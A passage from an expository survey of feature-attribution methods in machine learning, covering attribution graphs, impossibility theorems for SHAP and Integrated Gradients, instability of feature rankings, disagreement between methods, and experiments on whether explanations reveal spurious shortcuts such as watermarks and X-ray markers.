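Measurements by Ameisen and colleagues help explain why. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through internal features, and the rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret. When the researchers switched off one internal feature and measured the effect on another, the size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's prediction. When they altered internal values in both the replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one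 layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of reasoning in a graph therefore deserve less trust than single steps.

Because the method freezes the attention patterns, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" appeared to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acted mainly through attention, where their method could not detect it.

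Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Outsiders can now use it to look for cases where the method fails, but wider access does not by itself reduce the error terms.

### Scores for words and graphs of steps

For the Dallas prompt, Integrated Gradients or masking would probably give high scores to "Dallas" and "capital". Those scores would fit equally well with a model that works out the state first or one that has memorised "Austin" as the word that goes with "Dallas" and "capital". The graph and the California experiment can distinguish the two because they involve the intermediate step, the state, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

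Integrated Gradients always gives identical attributions to two networks whose outputs are identical for every input, which Sundararajan and colleagues considered a virtue. This property is desirable for finding out which words an answer depended on. But it also means the method can't show how a network reached the answer, since networks that work differently can have the same outputs.

The graph takes far more work. People have to train the replacement units beforehand, then decide what each internal feature means and which features belong together. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can identify key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, with more time needed for the experiments. They also warn against using the method to certify that a model is safe, because a search that finds no dangerous reasoning may have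 missed it. A lawyer who wants to know which clause of a contract led to an answer can instead delete the clause and run the model again.

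## What attributions cannot settle and why methods disagree

A refused loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would raise her score, and an attribution can mislead her about this. In the earlier example with two features, SHAP gave zero to a feature even though switching it would have moved the output from 1 to 1.5. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for a family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no way of reading the attribution can guarantee better answers to such questions than guessing.

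### A choice between two hypotheses

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's task as a statistical test. She cares about changes of at most *δ* in her income, and her two hypotheses are that the model's output rises with income over that range and that it falls. She sees the attribution but not the model, so she chooses between them by a rule such as "positive means rising".

Two probabilities measure how good her rule is. Specificity is her chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is her chance of switching to the second when that one is true. Both refer to the model on which her rule does worst. If she ignores the attribution and tosses a coin, both are 0.5. A biased coin raises one and lowers the other, but they still add up to 1. The theorem is that for every complete and linear method, and every rule,

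specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A complete method produces attributions that add up to the prediction minus the baseline output. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a method that is linear in the sense used here gives each feature the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the baseline must include feature values outside the range the user cares about, as a black image or a sample of training data nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition.

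Two invented models with one feature show why the theorem holds. The input is 5, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about values between 4 and 6. Each model's output follows a straight line between the points in the table:

| Value of the feature | 0 (baseline) | 4 | 5 (input) | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Output of model B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

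Near the input, model A rises and model B falls. Each has only one feature, so completeness fixes the attribution at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for both. If the user's rule turns 0.4 into "falling" with probability *h*, she is right about model B with probability *h* and about model A with probability 1 − *h*, so the two probabilities always add up to 1.

The attribution could also have been any other number. If model A's output at the baseline were 0.6, the attribution would be 0, and if it were 0.9, the attribution would be −0.3. Neither change affects the model between 4 and 6. The argument extends to many features by using models that ignore all but one, because linearity then gives that feature the same attribution as before.

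The theorem shows that for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, some models differ in exactly that way and still have the same attribution. This is a stronger result than the unsurprising fact that one number can't describe a whole curve.

### Average cases and models with separate regions

A worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages over a simple family of models, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with the input at 1 and *a* drawn from a standard normal distribution. For *n* = 2, the slope at the input is 2*a* − 1, which is positive when *a* exceeds 0.5. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is (*a* − 1) − 0.75*a* = 0.25*a* − 1, which is positive only when *a* exceeds 4. So for about 31% of the models, those with *a* between 0.5 and 4, the output rises with the input but the attribution is negative.

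A similar fault appears when a model treats two groups of cases differently. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies models that use different features in different regions of the input space. Suppose a lender's score equals an applicant's salary if she is an employee and her business assets if she is self-employed. Half the applicants are in each group, both amounts are scaled to average 0, and employment status, salary and business assets are independent.

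An employee with a salary of 1 and assets of 2 gets a score of 1. Her exact Shapley values are 0.75 for salary, 0.5 for assets and −0.25 for being an employee. Changing her assets would not change her score, yet they account for two fifths of the positive attribution because the calculation averages over cases in which her employment status is unknown. Amoukou and Brunel report that LIME also has difficulty finding the locally important features in such a model. They propose dividing the inputs into regions where similar features matter and measuring importance separately in each.

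### Recourse and spurious features

Recourse means finding a change that would get a person a better decision, which requires knowing which direction of change helps. To spot a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, a user has to know whether the output responds to it at all. The theorem applies to both tasks. A model may respond to the watermark even when the watermark's attribution is zero, and a large attribution does not establish that small changes to the watermark would alter this prediction.

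Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials that drew the first kind of conclusion, inferring from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. But the inference is unsafe for on/off features too, as the SHAP example with an output of 1 or 1.5 shows.

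Bilodeau and colleagues then tested whether real networks are easier to interpret than the theorem's worst cases. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three of images, and explained 20 predictions per network. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the attribution predicted the better direction, and whether its size predicted whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

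SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

These results need careful interpretation. The recourse test treats a positive SHAP value as a signal to raise that feature, which doesn't follow from SHAP's definition, so the test measures a common misreading. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, whereas people usually read a saliency map by region. LIME's better results came from a version that samples close to the input and fits a linear model to the raw features. The default software might not do as well, because its wide kernel makes it barely local.

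### Running the model on the change in question

Bilodeau and colleagues propose asking a precise question and running the model to answer it. For example, running the model once with the applicant's income raised from 30,000 to 35,000 and nothing else changed shows how that increase would affect the model's output.

A broader question needs more runs. Suppose a user wants to know whether any change of up to *δ* in a feature would move the output by at least *ε*. She tries *n* random values in that range and looks for a change. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the input, her chance of detecting the effect is

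1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ

and she never raises a false alarm. With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, this formula gives five runs a 92% chance of success. The limit on steepness matters because a narrow spike could otherwise sit between the values she tries. Knowing the limit does not rescue SHAP or Integrated Gradients, because the theorem still holds for models that obey it.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detection. That many runs is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

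Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant rarely has. The bank could run the queries for her, or give her a counterfactual explanation, which is an altered application that it would have approved. But *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that for arbitrary continuous models, a counterfactual gives no information about the model's other outputs unless there is a further guarantee of stability, for example that similar applications get the same decision. Without such a guarantee, if the bank tells her that an income of 40,000 would have been enough, she cannot infer that 41,000 would be.

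### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not apply to models that the user knows to be linear. In these models, a feature's exact weight is its Integrated Gradients attribution divided by the difference between its value and its baseline value, provided that the difference isn't zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient can perfectly distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the range of changes to the input is small enough. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still fail at this, however small the range, because they depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline.

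Knowledge about the model can help too. Suppose the bank builds its model so that a higher income never lowers the score. This rules out model B, whose output falls as income rises from 4 to 6. The attribution of 0.4 then means that the output rises somewhere between the baseline and the input, although it might level off below the applicant's income.

### When equally good models rank features differently

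Even a correct answer about one model may not survive the next round of training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied this problem for rankings of features by overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value over many cases. (They describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have them.)

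Caraker and colleagues consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on the first more.
- It is stable if it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with attributions adding up.

Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and two equally accurate models rely on them differently. Model 1 relies more on income and model 2 more on the ratio. The proof then takes four steps:

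1. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income.
2. A stable ranking must also put income first for model 2.
3. A faithful ranking must put the ratio first for model 2.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no ranking has all three properties.

This nearly restates the premise, because a single ranking can't match two models whose rankings differ. The practical questions are how often equally good models differ in this way and by how much. The paper is about overall rankings, but the four steps apply equally to a single applicant if the two models rank her features differently.

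Caraker and colleagues calculated the size of the effect for boosted trees, which a program builds one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever of two correlated features the first tree uses absorbs the signal they share. If their correlation is *ρ*, only a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the other feature's signal remains for later trees. The predicted ratio of their importances is therefore

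1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

At *ρ* = 0.9 this is 1/0.19, or about 5.3, so the first feature would get 84 of every 100 splits and the other 16, even if they were equally useful.

The measured ratios were much smaller. At the same correlation, the ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees with a single question, 1.30 for trees three questions deep and 2.49 for trees ten deep. Caraker and colleagues attribute the gap for single-question trees to the fact that one yes-or-no question captures only part of a feature's signal. They corrected the formula to 1/(1 − *αρ*²), with a fitted *α* of about 0.6, which gives 1.95. For trees three deep the fitted value was 0.3, and for trees ten deep the formula didn't fit. The corrected formula describes some kinds of tree, but it cannot predict the ratio for a new kind without fitting *α* again.

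### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets, varying only the random seed. In 52 of the data sets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features changed order of importance in more than 10% of the models. They introduce the 68% as the share of data sets where the most important feature changes, but they counted any correlated pair, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking.

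Correlation alone isn't enough to make the order of two features unstable. On a breast cancer data set, two measures of tumour cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. On Lending Club loan data, none of the three correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. It is unclear how large the difference has to be for the order to be stable. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the features' true effects, the order flipped 48% of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never in another.

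The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains several models, typically 25, averages each feature's importance over them and reports a tie when the difference is too small to trust. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the two tumour measures, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so there was only one possible average and no other to compare it with. The paper's formula suggests that this pair needs about 120 models.

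DASH also changes the subject of the explanation from one model to many. In a simulation of loan decisions, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging gave everyone a stable reason, drawn mostly from models that had no part in the refusal. That reason is a good summary of what this kind of model tends to learn from the data, but someone who wants to contest the decision needs an explanation of the model that made it.

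### The disagreement problem

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an attribution depends on the model, the input and the method. Caraker and colleagues varied the model, whereas the "disagreement problem" arises when different methods give conflicting explanations for the same model and input.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) gave the problem its name. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, all of whom used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but did not expect the numbers to match.

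Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures and applied them to six methods on four data sets. For a network trained on criminal records from COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases, so one method tended to rank high what the other ranked low. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when they scored the same image patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

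They then showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. Participants often chose a method because of its theory or publication date, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because an explanation that reveals an unexpected fault in the model will usually look wrong.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule of thumb, and five had no way to resolve them. The paper reports this as 86% of responses showing arbitrary rules or none, though the exact percentage means little with so few people. Only two participants mentioned checking the explanations with a measure such as fidelity.

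*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) later repeated the COMPAS comparison and also found disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines flood detection from radar images, describes how a single method's attributions change depending on how it hides parts of the image. *Position* (2026) argues that stability is a property of the model and method together, not of the model alone. Caraker and colleagues' breast cancer results fit this view. Retraining made 41% of feature pairs unstable under TreeSHAP, but 91% under permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values worsens a model's performance.

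### Different answers to different questions

One reply is that the methods only appear to contradict each other. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* argues that most of the disagreement comes from how methods measure effects, and that methods with different baselines address different questions. Sarpong and Commey likewise trace many conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline or how a method fills in missing features. In their view, asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense until someone has specified these choices.

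Attribution methods can disagree even on a model simple enough for anyone to read, such as 2*x*₁ + *x*₂. With *x*₁ = 0.1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, the gradient gives 2 and 1, ranking *x*₁ first, while Integrated Gradients gives 0.2 and 3, ranking *x*₂ first. Both are right, because the output is more sensitive to *x*₁ but *x*₂ accounts for most of the difference from the baseline. Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data show the same division. The gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other.

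Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem explains why the gap between these groups can be arbitrarily large. In a rich class of models, any local slope can occur with any complete and linear attribution, so knowing one does not help a user predict the other. When features are correlated, independent and conditional replacement can also give different scores. Two analysts who use the same version of SHAP may still disagree if they train their own models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds such differences between models whose predictions agree, and traces them to the type of model.

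*GRANITE* (2026) builds on the idea that explanation methods disagree for identifiable reasons. It holds the type of question fixed, treats the remaining differences as effects of how methods fill in missing features or handle interactions, and searches for regions of the input space where the explanations agree.

The reply convincingly explains much of the disagreement, but it is less helpful to users. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and the names of the methods do not tell her which of them addresses that question. Some conflicts also do not reflect a difference in meaning. For example, two runs of LIME with identical settings can disagree only because they drew different samples.

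Agreement between methods can mislead her as well. Every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives an attribution of 0.4 for both model A and model B. A dozen such methods could agree, and she still wouldn't know whether a higher income would raise or lower her score.

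## Whether explanations expose faulty models

Attribution methods cannot guarantee a correct answer about how a model responds to a feature, but they might still reveal faults often enough to be useful. Researchers can measure this by planting a fault in a model and checking whether people find it from the explanations. A fair test also needs sound models, because a method that made every model look faulty would otherwise get a perfect score.

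### The tests in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues began with a fault that was already in the data. Their text classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, partly by using words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. They trained a second classifier after removing many such words by hand, then tried both on web pages about the two subjects, 819 for each:

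| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Test accuracy favored the original classifier, even though it did little better than chance on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to choose between the original and cleaned classifiers by comparing their explanations. The participants had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for up to six documents, with up to six words in each explanation. Most chose the cleaned classifier, and they did so more often with LIME than with a simpler method that deletes words until the prediction changes.

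Other participants repaired the original classifier. Ten people marked words they thought it should not use, and the program retrained a separate classifier for each person. Five new people then did the same for each of those classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting ones, which produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know the pages existed.

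The best-known test used photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, one was a husky in snow that the classifier called a wolf, and one was a wolf without snow that it called a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, and answered again:

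| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from looking at the pictures a second time. It also did not include a good classifier, so it cannot show whether explanations would have made the students distrust one too.

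*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes larger experiments with 1,150 online participants, including a version of the wolf and husky task. One group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of visually striking regions, unrelated to the classifier. These maps made participants worse at predicting the classifier's decisions. An explanation therefore does not help just by making people look harder at the pictures.

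Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations with simulated users. They added ten artificial words that predicted the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1% and whose test accuracy differed by at least 5%. The simulated user distrusted every artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the right choice more often than the simpler method. But the simulated user could recognise every artificial word, so the test measured only whether the explanations displayed them.

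All these tests made the faults easy for explanations to expose. The faults were visible, and a reader could name them in a word, such as "snow" or "Posting". At least in the tests with people, the misleading cues were also strong. Every training picture with snow, for example, showed a wolf. The participants had further help, since the newsgroup readers could compare the faulty classifier with a better one and the students saw two mistakes that both suggested the model was relying on snow.

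### Choosing which explanations to show

Nobody can read explanations of thousands of predictions, so Ribeiro and colleagues devised a procedure called submodular pick to choose a few. It first explains the model's prediction for every available input. It then calculates each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all the explanations. Finally, it looks for a small set of inputs whose explanations contain features with the highest total importance, counting each feature only once even if several explanations contain it.

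Suppose four posts have these explanations, and every listed word has a weight of 1:

| Post | Words in the explanation |
|---|---|
| A | Posting, Host |
| B | Posting, Host |
| C | Posting, Re |
| D | God, church |

"Posting" appears three times, so its importance is √3, or 1.73. "Host" has an importance of 1.41, and the other three words have 1 each. If the reader has time for two posts, the program first takes A, which covers a total importance of 3.15. B would then add nothing, C would add 1 and D would add 2, so it takes D second.

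Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this one-at-a-time method always reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In the experiments, people chose the better newsgroup classifier much more often when submodular pick selected the posts than when the program selected them at random.

The procedure can only choose among features that the explanations already contain, and it favours common ones. It gives a rare fault little importance and may not select it. Ribeiro and colleagues also left open how to apply the procedure to photographs, where a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

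### Faults the user does not know to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ask whether explanations could expose a faulty model in a more realistic situation. An engineer receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, but she has no reason to suspect this.

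The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In the training pictures for one class, they planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to pictures the network had not assigned to that class and measured the share that switched to it. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and every class.

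They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the debate about sanity checks. A perfect map of a faulty network would mark only the tag. The table gives the similarity of the actual maps to this ideal when the picture contained a tag:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty network | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
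| Bone age, sound network | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, faulty network | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, sound network | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps of the faulty networks marked the tag, so an engineer who suspected it could find support in them. But the maps of the sound networks marked it too. For dog breeds, the sound network's gradient map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. Some attribution to the tag is not strictly an error, because a sound network may respond slightly to a tag without changing its answer. A reader would still take it as a sign that the network relies on the tag and reject a good model.

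A network's dependence on background blur was harder to detect. None of the methods reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A saliency map can only mark regions of an image, so a reader who sees the background highlighted can't tell that the network is responding to its sharpness.

Adebayo and colleagues also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of them knew about possible spurious signals and others did not. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept that the user defines with example pictures, and a method that lists the training pictures with most influence on a prediction. The median ratings were:

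| Explanation | Sound model, user not warned | Sound model, user warned | Faulty model, user not warned | Faulty model, user warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for unwarned users. That is a little too harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV, because unwarned users shown either method rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one. But their rating of 3, the midpoint of the scale, would probably not stop anyone from deploying the model.

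### Differences that a program can see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity scores were a poor measure. In one check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 out of a perfect 1 for resemblance to the ideal explanation. A difference between the heatmaps of a faulty network and a sound one is also hard to interpret, because even two sound networks will have somewhat different heatmaps if they start from different random weights.

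As an alternative, they trained many networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes, 100 faulty and 100 sound for each planted fault (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture). They then used 70 networks of each kind to train a separate classifier to tell faulty from sound by consistent differences in their explanations. They tested it on the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right half the time.

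With Integrated Gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on another. On the second set, it did almost as well with pictures that did not contain the fault and belonged to classes unrelated to it. People could see nothing unusual in those maps, so the explanations contain information about faults that human readers miss.

This helps the engineer less than it seems to, because the classifier learned from dozens of networks that had the fault it was looking for, and anyone who can build those already knows the fault. A detector trained on many kinds of planted fault might recognise an unfamiliar one, but Cardozo and colleagues trained and tested on one fault at a time. They recommend looking for ways to extract the hidden information, which users have not had access to in the tests so far.

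### Watermarks that the model had never learned to use

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined false alarms more closely. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark helped predict the answer. In the second, half of each group had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

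The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. They gave a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture 92% of the time, but this fell to 79% when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. If attribution reflects what a network has learned, it should single out these networks.

Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in shares. The methods hardly distinguished networks trained on predictive watermarks from those trained on unpredictive ones. When a test picture had a watermark, the marked area received about twice the average attribution, whichever version of the data the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while the type of watermark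 used in training explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark scored high even for networks trained without any watermarks.

Brightness was part of the cause. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding so that large numbers stood for dark pixels, which did not change how the pictures looked to people. Two of the five methods then gave watermarked areas lower scores than the same areas without a watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of network, as expected of a method that multiplies by the pixel's value.

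The experiment discarded the signs of the attributions, which in the sanity checks held much of the information about what a network had learned. Keeping them might separate the networks better. A network may also need to detect an unpredictive watermark so that it can discount the mark and recognise the animal underneath, but that cannot explain the high scores from networks trained without watermarks.

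These results cast doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when researchers used LRP on a classifier that recognised horses. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on horse pictures, and the researchers concluded that the classifier was using it. They may well be right, but Clark and colleagues' networks produced such maps whether or not the networks had learned to use the watermark.

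The strength of a fault also affects the chance of finding it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured patch to dog pictures in a small image collection, varying the share of dog pictures with the patch across 17 levels from none to all, and then added the patch to pictures of ships. The more dog pictures had contained the patch, the more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which researchers insert words as shortcuts, confirm that the model uses them and check whether they rank near the top of the attributions. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that such tests have covered only extreme shortcuts. Good results on extreme shortcuts are weak evidence about subtler ones.

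TCAV, the most useful method in Adebayo and colleagues' user study, did poorly in a different test. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained classifiers at four levels of shortcut and checked whether attributions to genuine concepts fell as the classifiers relied on them less. TCAV's scores showed no significant relationship on either of two image datasets, with correlations of 0.27 and −0.42. The two results are compatible because a user can use TCAV to test for a tag she already suspects, while its scores for ordinary concepts may not reveal that a shortcut has replaced them.

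### Faults that researchers found and fixed

Attribution has nevertheless helped people find real faults, usually in combination with other evidence. Early in the pandemic, many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, taking the positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks and found that they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps suggested the cause of the fault that this test had revealed. The maps often highlighted laterality markers, the symbols that show which side of the patient is which, and these looked different in the two sources.

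DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspicion directly on the networks by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved with the marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, which addresses the objection that markers attract attribution only because they are bright.

They also found that testing at new hospitals can miss some shortcuts. A network can infer a patient's sex or position from an X-ray, and if these are related to COVID-19 at both the original and the new hospitals, a network that relies on them will pass the external test. Explanations could help reveal such a shortcut if the reader recognised what they showed.

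In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found and repaired faults in two cases. The first involved CLIP, a widely used model that learns by matching pictures with captions and supplies features to other classifiers. A variant of LRP showed that CLIP treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a logo in the corner. When they added a logo to every test picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal units that responded most to text restored accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%.

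The second was a detector of manufacturing defects. LRP showed that some of its decisions depended on fine-grained noise in the background. Kauffmann and colleagues guessed that a smoother method of shrinking the pictures would make the detector less accurate. When they tested this, the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Slightly blurring the input raised the score to 0.93. The explanation helped them predict a failure that the original test data could not have shown, although the change in conditions was simulated.

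It is not always clear whether a suspicious feature is a fault. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Erasing the skull from the scans with software, as hospitals and researchers often do, raised accuracy from 71.1% to 81.6%, and heatmaps pointed to the brain outline that the software had created. Tinauer and colleagues then retrained the networks on black-and-white silhouettes, which contain no brain texture, and accuracy was still between 78.1% and 81.6%. This is good evidence that the networks hardly needed texture. But Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so its outline may contain real signs of disease as well as traces of the software.

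Repairing a fault can be as hard as finding it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared ways to correct image classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut is strong. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which works as follows:

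1. A program alters each training picture slightly until the classifier changes its answer, for instance from "not smiling" to "smiling".
2. An expert, or a model without the fault, judges whether the altered face is really smiling.
3. If only a watermark has changed, the altered picture joins the training data with its old label, "not smiling".
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged data.

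Bender is one of the inventors of this method, so others need to repeat the comparison. Most rival methods require information about which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to supply this information by grouping similar attribution maps, but the grouping worked poorly for complex features and rare cases.

### Conditions for finding a fault

Explanations are most likely to expose a faulty model when it relies heavily on a feature it shouldn't use, the explained inputs contain that feature, and a reader can both see it and recognise the problem. Sound models can produce the same explanations, so someone must then change the suspected feature and check whether the model's output changes too.

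Engineers can easily overlook the need for inputs that contain the fault. If a hospital's marker appears in 6% of X-rays, an engineer who reads ten explanations chosen at random has a 46% chance of seeing at least one that involves the marker. If it appears in 2%, her chance is 18%. Adebayo and colleagues add that she must request the attribution for the class that the marker predicts, since maps for other classes may not show it.

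Whether readers recognise a model's fault depends on what they know. In *Mask of Truth*, SHAP maps of chest X-rays showed that a model was using pacemakers as evidence of an enlarged heart. A doctor can understand this at once, because people with heart disease are more likely to have a pacemaker. Other maps highlighted the edges of the image, far from the heart, for no apparent reason. A shortcut based on the noise of a particular scanner might not show up in a local explanation.

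One way to search for an unknown fault is to look for predictions that the model makes in an unusual way. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Which Modality Decides?* for models that read an image together with a text, such as an X-ray and a doctor's notes. Their program edits both until the prediction changes. It then restores the original image and text, separately and together, to measure how much of the prediction depends on each and on their combination. A human reviewer receives the predictions that depend on them in unusual proportions, along with the edit that changed each prediction.

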